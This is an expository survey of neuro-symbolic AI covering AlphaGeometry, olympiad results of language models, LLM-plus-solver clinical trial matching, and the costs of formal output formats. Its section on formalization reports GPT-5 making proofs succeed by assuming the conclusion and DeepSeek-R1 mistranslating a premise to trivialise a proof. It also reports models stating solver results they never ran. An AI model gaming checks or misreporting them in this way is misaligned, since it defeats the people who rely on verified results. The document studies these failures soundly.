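AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, uses a language model only to suggest points to add to a diagram. People write the problem in symbols, and a program applies the rules of plane geometry to them. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof, whereas in the test with even and odd digits, DeepProbLog applied a correct rule to digits that its network had misread. The rules also greatly increased what AlphaGeometry could do. In 2025, however, general language models writing ordinary prose scored higher at the International Mathematical Olympiad than Google DeepMind's specialised systems had a year earlier, so it is less clear that such rules are still needed.

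### How the two parts take turns

The rule-based part of the prover in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a deduction engine with two components. One applies geometric rules of the form "if these statements are true, so is this one". The other writes equalities between angles, lengths or ratios as linear equations and solves them together. For example, it concludes from a + c = 2b and a + c = 2d that b = d. Taking logarithms makes equations between ratios linear, so AB/CD = EF/GH becomes log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH. The two components alternate until neither finds anything new, usually within seconds.

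If the derived facts include the statement to be proved, the search ends. Otherwise the engine can't go further, because it only derives facts about points already in the diagram. Many proofs need an extra point or line, and there are infinitely many to choose from. The language model, a small network with 151 million weights, takes the problem as input and outputs one construction, such as "construct point X so that ABCX is a parallelogram". The engine then runs again on the larger diagram. The search runs for up to 16 rounds and keeps the 512 sequences of constructions that the language model scores highest.

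Trinh and colleagues illustrate the loop with a triangle ABC in which AB = AC. The task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine cannot prove this from the three corners alone, so the language model adds a point.

| Step | Supplied by | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| AB = AC | Problem | Given |
| Let D be the midpoint of BC | Language model | None |
| BD = DC, and B, D and C lie on one line | Engine | Definition of a midpoint |
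| Angle ABD = angle ACD | Engine | Triangles ABD and ACD have three equal sides, since they share AD |
| Angle ABC = angle ACB | Engine | D lies on BC, so these are the same two angles |

The rules also produced the network's training data. Trinh and colleagues generated random diagrams, let the engine derive everything it could, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. When a proof used points that were not needed to state the conclusion, they presented those points as constructions in the training data. This gave 100 million different theorems with proofs, none written by people, and about 9 million of the proofs contained constructions. The biologists who studied promoters had only 106 examples, whereas exact rules can generate as many correct examples as computing time allows.

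The language model was trained first on all the proofs, then on those with constructions. When Trinh and colleagues skipped the first stage, the system solved 21 test problems instead of 25. They suggest that a construction's usefulness depends on what the engine can do with it, and that the network learns this from the engine's ordinary deductions.

### Results on olympiad problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly competition for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 geometry problems from olympiads since 2000.

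| System | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing complete proofs | 0 |
| Wu's method | 10 |
| Engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with constructions suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with human-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The heuristics are experts' rules of thumb for adding points. One is to extend AO beyond O to a point C with OC = OA when OA and OB are equal and perpendicular. Trinh and colleagues ran this version on 250 parallel processes for an hour and a half to match AlphaGeometry's computing time, so extra time does not explain why the learned suggestions did better.

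Wu's method turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations. In theory it can decide every problem in the test, but it often takes too long, and it does not give a readable proof. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) lists a later result by Sinha and colleagues, who solved 21 of the 30 problems by combining Wu's method with the engine, without any neural network. This reduces the language model's lead over the best purely rule-based result from seven problems to four, though some of the rule-based answers come without a readable proof.

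AlphaGeometry's lead was also smaller on an easier collection of 231 problems from textbooks, regional competitions and famous theorems. It solved 98.7% of them, and the engine with human heuristics solved 92.2%. AlphaGeometry's training data contained nearly 20 of these problems but none of the 30 olympiad problems.

AlphaGeometry 2 has a faster engine, a larger language model based on Google's Gemini, and parallel searches that share the facts they prove. Chervonyi and colleagues tested it on all 45 geometry problems from the olympiads of 2000 to 2024, which became 50 after they split some in two. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42, the original AlphaGeometry 27, and the new engine alone 16. They estimated the average gold medallist's score at 40.9. The lead of about one problem over human medallists is only approximate, because in the earlier test a student who earned four of the seven points was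 credited with 0.57 of a problem, while a program got credit only for a complete solution.

GPT-4's score of zero does not measure what the rules contributed, because GPT-4 had not learned from the same data. Chervonyi and colleagues made a fairer comparison by having AlphaGeometry 2's own language models write whole proofs without the engine. Most individual steps were valid, but the models could not complete a proof. On this evidence, the rules greatly improve performance. The comparison is still somewhat biased towards the rules, since nobody had tuned the models for writing whole proofs. The paper's conclusion describes the models as "quite capable" of generating full proofs, which is hard to reconcile with its appendix.

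### Why the rules cost little, and what they exclude

The rules of plane geometry are exact, so a correct deduction never has to be undone. The river models' equations, by contrast, could be wrong or incomplete, and their networks had to compensate for them. Dividing the work between the language model and the engine also protects the result from bad suggestions, because the engine still has to derive the conclusion.

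Relying on the engine limits the system to problems that the engine's language can express. The original language could express 66% of the olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, which is why AlphaGeometry solved 83% of its own 30-problem test but only 54% of the full set. Chervonyi and colleagues raised coverage to 88% by adding, among other things, moving points and linear equations of angles and distances. The extended language still could not express solid geometry, inequalities, non-linear equations or problems with an arbitrary number of points.

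AlphaGeometry 2's eight failures show how much its rules limit it. Its language cannot express six of the problems, and the other two call for advanced techniques, such as inversion, that its engine lacks. The engine could in principle solve these two with longer proofs, but the search found none. Geometry is also only part of the olympiad, which includes algebra, number theory and combinatorics as well.

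Someone also has to translate each problem into the engine's language. Chervonyi and colleagues tried to automate this with Gemini, which correctly translated 33 of the 44 problems that the language can express. A mistranslated problem can still lead to a valid proof, but of a different theorem. Even a careful translation can lose part of the original problem. AlphaGeometry's proof of a 2004 problem never used one of the given conditions, so Trinh and colleagues credit it with discovering a more general theorem. But the original problem required a certain point to lie between B and C, and the general theorem only guarantees that it lies on the line through them.

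### What the proof explains

Anyone who knows geometry can check every deduction in an AlphaGeometry proof. The proof is also faithful, in that the engine did derive the conclusion by those steps. But it leaves out parts of the search, namely the failed attempts and any unnecessary constructions, which the program removes after finding a proof.

The proof also does not explain why the language model chose a particular construction. In the isosceles triangle, D could also have been the foot of the perpendicular from A, or the point where the bisector of angle A meets BC. All three descriptions give the same point, and each leads to a short proof. The finished proof shows that the midpoint works, but not why the network proposed it, which depends on its 151 million weights. AlphaGeometry 2's language model also receives lists of what the engine has proved, what would follow if the goal were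 true, and what appears true in the diagram. A reader can inspect these lists but cannot see how the network used them.

A suggested construction may often reflect little insight. Chervonyi and colleagues looked at 26 problems that require a construction. Their models solved two when limited to their single most likely answer, with no further search, and nine when they gave 32 varied answers. Much of the system's success therefore comes from trying many constructions and using the engine to reject those that don't help.

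Expert readers accepted AlphaGeometry's proofs as correct but did not always find them natural. Trinh and colleagues sent its solutions to olympiad problems from 2000 and 2015 to the coach of the United States olympiad team, who recommended full marks. But they also found that the program uses much more basic tools than people do, which makes its proofs harder to read. They heavily shortened and edited its proof of a hard 2015 problem before printing it.

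The geometry experts who worked with Chervonyi and colleagues said many AlphaGeometry 2 solutions showed "superhuman creativity". One solution adds a single point that connects parts of the diagram that seem unrelated. Another adds 13 points, most of which, according to the paper, people would not think of constructing. This doesn't matter to a reader who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a student who wants to learn how to find such points gets little help, much as medical students could not learn from MYCIN's rules why those rules held.

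### General models that write in prose

At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 30 seconds, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selects the problems, gave the solution full marks. Google DeepMind used it alongside AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check each step. Together they solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal, although they took two to three days.

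A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42 points, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. That was the minimum score for gold. The systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language, as Wilkins (2025) reported in *New Scientist*. As recently as February 2025, Chervonyi and colleagues had reported that OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini reasoning model solved none of the 50 geometry problems.

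It is less certain who verified the 2025 scores, and how. The newsletter The Sizzle reports that OpenAI arranged its own grading, and quotes the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the organisers could not validate the methods, the computing power used or whether people had helped. In *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, one of the competition's markers recalls company representatives at the closing party asking markers to assess solutions on the spot. Official marking uses confidential schemes and discussion among several markers. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post about the event, argues that consulting a few individual markers does not make a result "officially graded".

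In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote), announced that their models had achieved perfect scores of 42. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that only seven of the 666 students did the same. Xiaohongshu said that it had received the problems after the students finished, that nobody had helped its model, and that the organisers had graded the solutions. Deedy Das, an investor, also reported perfect scores for four other models he had tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI.

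These results are not equally well supported. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that the olympiad's organisers assessed the Huawei and Xiaohongshu solutions, while AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded the solutions in Das's test. An AI grader can miss an error that a human marker would catch. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) reports that the two companies have not published enough to compare the models' size, computing resources or number of attempts.

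A proof in prose can be easier to read than one built from AlphaGeometry's small steps, and it can cover any branch of mathematics. But no engine has checked it, and a plausible sentence may hide a gap, so a competent person has to read the whole argument. Wilkins reports that experts wanted formal proofs for this reason. The prose also may not describe how the model found the answer, although a correct proof establishes the theorem either way.

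### The bitter lesson and a reply

The move from specialised provers to general models fits Rich Sutton's argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton claims that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have been the most effective by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling cost of computing. Researchers usually plan as if computing power were fixed, which makes adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But far more computing power becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical project, and methods that can use it overtake those built on human knowledge.

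One of Sutton's examples is chess. The program that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Sutton recalls that this dismayed researchers who had tried to build a human understanding of the game into their programs.

AlphaGeometry partly supports Sutton's argument. The prover solved 25 problems with learned constructions and 18 with the experts' heuristics. Trinh and colleagues ran 100,000 processors for 72 hours to generate the training data. Chervonyi and colleagues found that a language model trained on proofs translated into English did as well as one trained on a specialised geometry language. They conclude that language models may eventually solve problems without a separate engine, but expect such engines to remain essential until the models are faster and stop hallucinating.

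But AlphaGeometry kept the rules of deduction. The chess program also needed the rules for how pieces move, even if it lacked strategic knowledge. Such rules define which moves or proof steps are valid, while expert advice helps choose among them. Sutton's examples are strongest as evidence against expert advice, which a system with enough computing power can learn to improve on. They give less reason to discard an exact definition, especially one that also lets people check the result.

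Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue that larger networks and more data will not be enough. They say that neural networks still reason unreliably, cannot guarantee that their outputs obey a constraint, and do not easily incorporate expert knowledge. They cite studies from Apple and Salesforce in which language models struggled to carry out procedures exactly. They present AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof as evidence that combining networks with symbolic reasoning works. They add that many language models now use code interpreters, which are symbolic systems, and that people often credit the network alone for the results.

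Belle and Marcus argue more convincingly about guarantees than about capability. AlphaGeometry's engine accepts only steps that its rules allow, and training cannot give a model that writes proofs in prose the same guarantee. But they do not discuss the gold-medal scores of July 2025, which weaken the case that olympiad mathematics needs a symbolic engine. They also count code interpreters as symbolic components, which makes their position hard to test because nearly every successful system would then support it. They acknowledge in a footnote that it is debatable whether an interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver.

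Their own conclusion is cautious. They consider hybrids probably necessary for progress but not sufficient.

The olympiad scores are not enough to tell which side is right. AlphaGeometry and the recent general models differ not only in whether they use rules but also in size, training data, computing power and the range of problems they attempt. The companies have published so little that outsiders cannot tell whether the 2026 systems used symbolic tools. In a 2025 post quoted by The Sizzle, the mathematician Terence Tao warned against simple comparisons between models when the companies choose their own test conditions.

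The comparisons within AlphaGeometry are more informative, because they change one part at a time. They show that exact rules helped a small language model solve problems that it could not solve alone. They don't show whether a current general model would also benefit. Researchers could test this by giving such a model the same problems and computing time with and without a deduction engine. The problems would have to be harder than the olympiad's, since a model that already scores 42 out of 42 has no room to improve.

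## Language models whose decisions pass through written medical criteria

A 2026 system for matching patients to clinical trials uses a language model to translate a patient's record and a trial's entry criteria into formal statements. A logic program then checks whether they are compatible. AlphaGeometry's users had to translate most problems into symbols themselves, because automatic translation was unreliable. The matching system was more accurate than the same language models answering on their own, mainly because it rejected more patients who did not qualify, but it also rejected more who did. People can inspect the logic program's check but can't see why the language model translated a sentence the way it did.

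### From a patient record to a verdict

A clinical trial admits only patients who meet its written criteria, such as an age range, a minimum blood value or no earlier chemotherapy. Hospital staff usually compare these criteria with patients' records by hand. *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (Qu, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid model that automates the comparison.

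The language model first chooses variables, such as Age, and writes the trial's criteria as constraints on them, such as Age ≥ 18. It then writes the patient's details as values, such as Age = 52. A program called Z3 checks whether all the statements can be true together. If they can, the system classifies the patient as eligible, and otherwise as ineligible. If a syntax error prevents Z3 from running the statements, the language model receives the error message and tries again.

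This check favours patients whose records are incomplete. If the record does not mention something, the variable has no value, and Z3 is free to choose one that satisfies the criterion. The system therefore adds a step called abduction, which means assuming the facts that would best explain what is in the record. The patient is eligible if

F ∪ I ∪ L

has no contradiction, where F is the set of recorded facts, I the set of assumed facts and L the set of trial criteria.

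Suppose a 67-year-old woman's record gives a haemoglobin level of 11.2 g/dL and notes that she does her own shopping and gardening, but doesn't include an ECOG score, which rates how much an illness limits daily life. A trial of home care requires haemoglobin of at least 9 g/dL and an ECOG score of 3 or more. A score of 0 means fully active, and 3 means spending more than half of one's waking hours in a bed or chair.

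| Text | Formal statement | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin 11.2 g/dL | Haemoglobin = 11.2 | Record |
| Haemoglobin of at least 9 g/dL | Haemoglobin ≥ 9 | Trial |
| ECOG score of 3 or more | ECOG ≥ 3 | Trial |
| Does her own shopping and gardening | ECOG ≤ 1 | Assumed by the language model |

The patient meets the first criterion because 11.2 is more than 9. Without the last row, Z3 could set ECOG to 3 and would accept her. With that row, ECOG would have to be both at most 1 and at least 3, so Z3 reports a contradiction and the system rejects her.

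A doctor can follow this reasoning and correct it. If she knows that the patient has since become bedridden, she can change the assumed score and run the check again. But Z3 treats an assumed value like a recorded one, so a wrong assumption can exclude someone who qualifies. In Qu and colleagues' worked example, Z3 returns only "unsat" for a rejected patient, and the reader has to find the conflicting statements, which is easy with four statements but gets harder as more are added.

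### Accuracy on 600 patient–trial pairs

Qu and colleagues tested the system on TREC Clinical Trials, a public benchmark that pairs patient descriptions with trial documents. They drew 100 eligible and 100 ineligible pairs from each of the 2021, 2022 and 2023 editions. The 2023 edition describes patients through questionnaires, which leave more unstated. They used three open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b, Olmo-3-32B-Think and Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct. The table shows accuracy averaged across the three models.

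| Method | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.5% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| Step-by-step prompting | 66.3% | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| Formal statements, judged by the language model | 63.8% | 65.7% | 67.2% |
| Formal statements, checked by Z3 | 70.3% | 72.7% | 74.3% |
| Formal statements with abduction, checked by Z3 | 69.1% | 73.7% | 75.7% |

Writing the problem formally helped little when the language model also judged the result. Most of the improvement came with the Z3 solver. Abduction raised accuracy by only 0.4 points on average over the three years, and lowered it in 2021.

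Abduction was more useful in a test designed for it. Qu and colleagues took 100 cases that both Z3 versions had classified correctly. They used another language model to remove or weaken some of the evidence in two different ways, without changing the right answer. The version with abduction classified 98% of the altered cases correctly and wrongly accepted two patients. The version without it classified 91.5% correctly and wrongly accepted 15.

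The full system was more accurate overall, but it wrongly rejected more eligible patients than direct answering did. On the 2023 pairs, direct answering accepted 91.3% of eligible patients but rejected only 24.7% of ineligible ones, while the full system classified 75.7% of each group correctly. Qu and colleagues apply these rates to a hospital screening 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are eligible. Direct answering would give staff a list of about 762 people, including 46 of the 50, while the full system would list about 268, including 38 of the 50.

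They describe the loss of eligible patients as slight, but in 2022 the system accepted 57.3% of eligible patients, compared with 88.7% for direct answering. At those rates, it would find 29 of the 50 eligible patients instead of 44. A coordinator with little time might still prefer the shorter list, but a patient with no other treatment options probably would not.

### Where step-by-step prompting did as well

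Qu and colleagues also grouped the pairs by text length and by the number of numerical criteria. Accuracy is again averaged over the three language models.

| Group | Step-by-step prompting | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Under 43 words | 69.8% | 69.1% |
| 43–75 words | 65.0% | 72.0% |
| 76–121 words | 61.7% | 67.7% |
| 122–208 words | 62.1% | 72.6% |
| 209–378 words | 65.7% | 77.2% |
| 379 words or more | 65.4% | 73.6% |
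| No numerical criteria | 65.2% | 71.8% |
| 1 numerical criterion | 65.6% | 70.3% |
| 2 numerical criteria | 66.7% | 75.9% |
| 3–5 numerical criteria | 64.1% | 73.5% |
| 6 or more numerical criteria | 63.2% | 69.8% |

Step-by-step prompting was slightly better on the shortest texts, and the full system's lead was generally larger on longer ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this lead mainly to explicit structure such as numerical thresholds. The table only partly supports this, because the lead was 6.6 points both for pairs with no numerical criteria and for pairs with six or more.

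The two methods also made different mistakes. In a comparison whose totals match the results for gpt-oss-120b, both were right on 340 of the 600 pairs and both wrong on 80. The full system alone was right on 106, and step-by-step prompting alone was right on 74. Choosing the better method for every pair would give 87% accuracy, but nobody has shown how to make that choice in advance. When the researchers examined some of the disagreements by hand, the full system did better on numerical limits and borderline values. Step-by-step prompting did better on questions of time, where it was right nine times and the full system never was.

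The comparison probably understates what step-by-step prompting can do. The prompt required the language model to give its final answer before its reasoning. Language models write text in order, so reasoning written after an answer cannot improve it. Two of the three models can reason before their visible answer, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. The formal prompts also contained a long worked example, which the free-answer prompts lacked.

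The system was also slower. With gpt-oss-120b, it averaged 6.0 seconds per case, compared with 2.2 for step-by-step prompting. With Olmo, it took 81 seconds, compared with 13.

### What can go wrong in translation

As in other hybrids, the formal statements faithfully explain only the last step. They don't show why the language model wrote ECOG ≤ 1 instead of ECOG ≤ 2, or whether it overlooked a sentence. To catch such errors, a reader has to compare the statements with the original text.

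Qu and colleagues give examples of these errors but no overall rate. In one case, the language model assigned no values to a patient's hernia details, and Z3 accepted the patient, who should have been rejected. In another, the system misread the threshold for a narrowed artery, which differed for patients with and without symptoms.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) reports how often criteria were translated correctly in VERDICT, a similar trial-matching system. In an audit of 348 criteria from 40 trials, 328 (94.3%) were translated fully correctly by a lenient standard. Of the 20 errors, eight involved the nesting of conditions, seven involved negation, four were omissions and one changed a condition's meaning.

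Those 20 errors could affect as many as half of the 40 trials, but translation changed the decision for only about ten of 363 patient–trial pairs (2.8%). Correct decisions are weak evidence of a correct translation, because a wrongly translated criterion changes a decision only if the patient's eligibility depends on it. For example, a system that drops the rule "no earlier chemotherapy" will still decide correctly for everyone who has never had chemotherapy.

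A language model can also make a proof succeed by changing what has to be proved. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems in English to translate into Lean, the proof language that AlphaProof uses. They found no systematic cheating when a model translated and proved in one pass. When the model had to finalise its translation first and then prove the conclusion from it, GPT-5 added new assumptions in the second stage in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, GPT-5 had assumed the conclusion.

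Comparing the two stages exposes this kind of change automatically. DeepSeek-R1's errors were harder to detect because it made them in the first stage. One problem stated that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asked whether it had won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the statement about Tokyo as if it were about the last summer Olympics, which made the proof trivial. Lean accepted the proof, and the language model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge missed the mistranslation. As with reasoning shortcuts, the logic and the answer were correct even though a symbol had the wrong meaning.

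### Formal translation in contracts and medical reviews

The trial-matching results show that formal translation can improve accuracy, but a study of contracts shows that the effect depends heavily on the language model. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) used 610 examples based on confidentiality agreements. In each, a language model had to decide whether a clause implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither.

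The table compares two kinds of free answer with answers from Z3. For the first kind, the model received the guidelines that human annotators had used. For the second, it received the same prompt as for formal reasoning but answered directly. The last column shows how often the model's code was still unusable after three attempts to repair it.

| Language model | Free answer, annotators' guidelines | Free answer, formal prompt | Translation checked by Z3 | Unusable code |
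|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 74.5% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 58.8% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

The formal route raised Claude's accuracy by 11 points compared with the better free answers, and lowered that of the other four models by 6 to 23 points. When both routes used the formal prompt, the formal route raised accuracy for three models and lowered it for two. With Z3, DeepSeek and Llama scored below the 48% that always choosing the most common answer would have achieved.

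Unusable code explains only some of these losses. On the examples where DeepSeek's code ran, its accuracy was about 59%, nine points below its best free answers. Wang and colleagues found that models also added assumptions that were not in the contract or left out ones that the proof needed. The formal route did worse even though the labels strongly favoured it, since the researchers had rewritten them to follow strict logical definitions.

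They also asked each model to write the formal statements and report what the solver would conclude, without running it. For all five models, these reports were more accurate than the real solver's results, with Claude reaching 83.0%. But many of the reported conclusions were not the ones Z3 reached when the researchers ran it, from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen when unusable code is excluded. An explanation that cites a logical check is faithful only if the check was run and determined the answer.

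Rules help more reliably when experts have already written them in a usable form. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has written rules for judging how likely a study is to be biased, based on answers to detailed questions about it. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) compares two ways of using the same language model. In one, the model answers the questions and a program applies the rules. In the other, the model gives the judgement directly.

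With Qwen3 32B, the rules raised overall accuracy from 34.9% to 58.4%, but direct judgement was slightly more accurate in the first of the five areas they cover (59.0% against 57.5%). The language model did not have to translate any rules here, which removed one source of error, but it still had to answer the detailed questions correctly.

### The cost of a fixed format

Part of the performance loss may come just from making a language model write in a rigid format. Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that format restrictions reduced reasoning accuracy. Newer studies mostly test JSON, a machine-readable format of labelled fields. JSON is much simpler than a logical translation, so these studies cover only part of what a system like the trial matcher has to do.

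*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models with four formats on mathematics, science and logic problems. Asking for a format lowered the average accuracy of the six open-weight models by 0.9 to 6.6 points. Three recent closed models did slightly better with a format than without one.

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) argues that the loss in performance depends on how close a model is to its limits. On easy school problems, JSON made little difference. The table gives results for hard competition problems, where the JSON instructions required several fields of explanation as well as the answer. The last column comes from separate runs in which the model reasoned freely and then converted its solution to JSON.

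| Language model | Free step-by-step answer | JSON throughout | Reasoning first, then JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 88.7% | 94.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 52.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 44.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 34.3% | 56.7% |

Even Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on harder competition mathematics, a difference of seven questions out of 133. Haiku lost much more, mostly because the length limit cut off its answers. This may explain why Lee and colleagues found no loss for Haiku on a different set of competition problems. GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points with a limit four times as long, so the length limit was not the only cause.

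Researchers disagree about whether the loss comes mainly from asking for a format or from enforcing it. Software enforces a format as a hard constraint by blocking any next piece of text that would break it. Lee and colleagues attribute an average loss of 3.9 points to the request and 1.6 to enforcement. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern on 200 school mathematics problems. Requesting JSON lowered scores only slightly, but enforcing it lowered them by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

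Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Constrained Decoding* that much of the apparent loss in performance comes from unfair comparisons, in which the free and constrained versions had different prompts or answer formats. Suppose a model gives the right next word a probability of 0.6, a wrong but permitted word 0.2 and forbidden words a total of 0.2. Blocking the forbidden words raises the probability of the right one to 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. So with the same prompt, format and reasoning, blocking can only help, as long as the rule permits the correct answer. In one of their tests, enforcing the rules raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 69.4% to 72.4%.

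This proof covers only the final answer, once the reasoning is complete. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that constraining the reasoning itself can help or hurt. A format that leaves no room for reasoning could therefore still cause a large loss, as may have happened with Llama.

All this suggests letting a language model reason freely before it writes formal statements. In the trial-matching system, the model was instructed to reason briefly before writing code in the version with abduction, but to write only code in the version without it. Some of abduction's small advantage may therefore come from reasoning first.

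### Symbolic checkpoints inside a language model

In the trial matcher, people can read the formal statements only after the language model has finished writing them. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) proposes placing readable symbols at points inside the model's own computation, called checkpoints. People must be able to understand a checkpoint without using another tool to decode it, and changing a checkpoint must change the computation that follows.

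Yang's example is a customer-service system that handles refund requests. One checkpoint holds the refund amount. If the system sets it to $500 for a $50 order, an employee or an automatic check could correct it before the system pays. The neural computation between checkpoints would stay unreadable. Yang considers this necessary because making every part of a large model readable would greatly reduce the number of concepts it can represent.

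Concept bottleneck models already have one such checkpoint, a layer of named concepts, and other researchers have built language models the same way. Yang argues that one checkpoint is too few for a long computation, because an auditor could see that something had gone wrong but not at which step. With several checkpoints, the auditor could look for the first wrong value.

Yang reports no experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how accurate such a language model would be. The existing example he cites, NLProlog, builds proofs from readable steps and uses a neural network to measure how similar two terms are. Yang acknowledges that most systems of this kind are small and limited to one type of task. Nobody has a set of symbols broad enough for everything a general language model does, even though the Cyc project began building one by hand in the 1980s. Designers would also have to decide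 which knowledge to express as exact rules and which to leave to the network.

The two requirements also do not guarantee that a checkpoint measures what its label says. The concept scores in the bird models met both requirements but still carried other information. A refund amount is easier to verify because an auditor can compare it with the payment. The auditor would need labelled cases to test whether a checkpoint called "customer is telling the truth" measures that.
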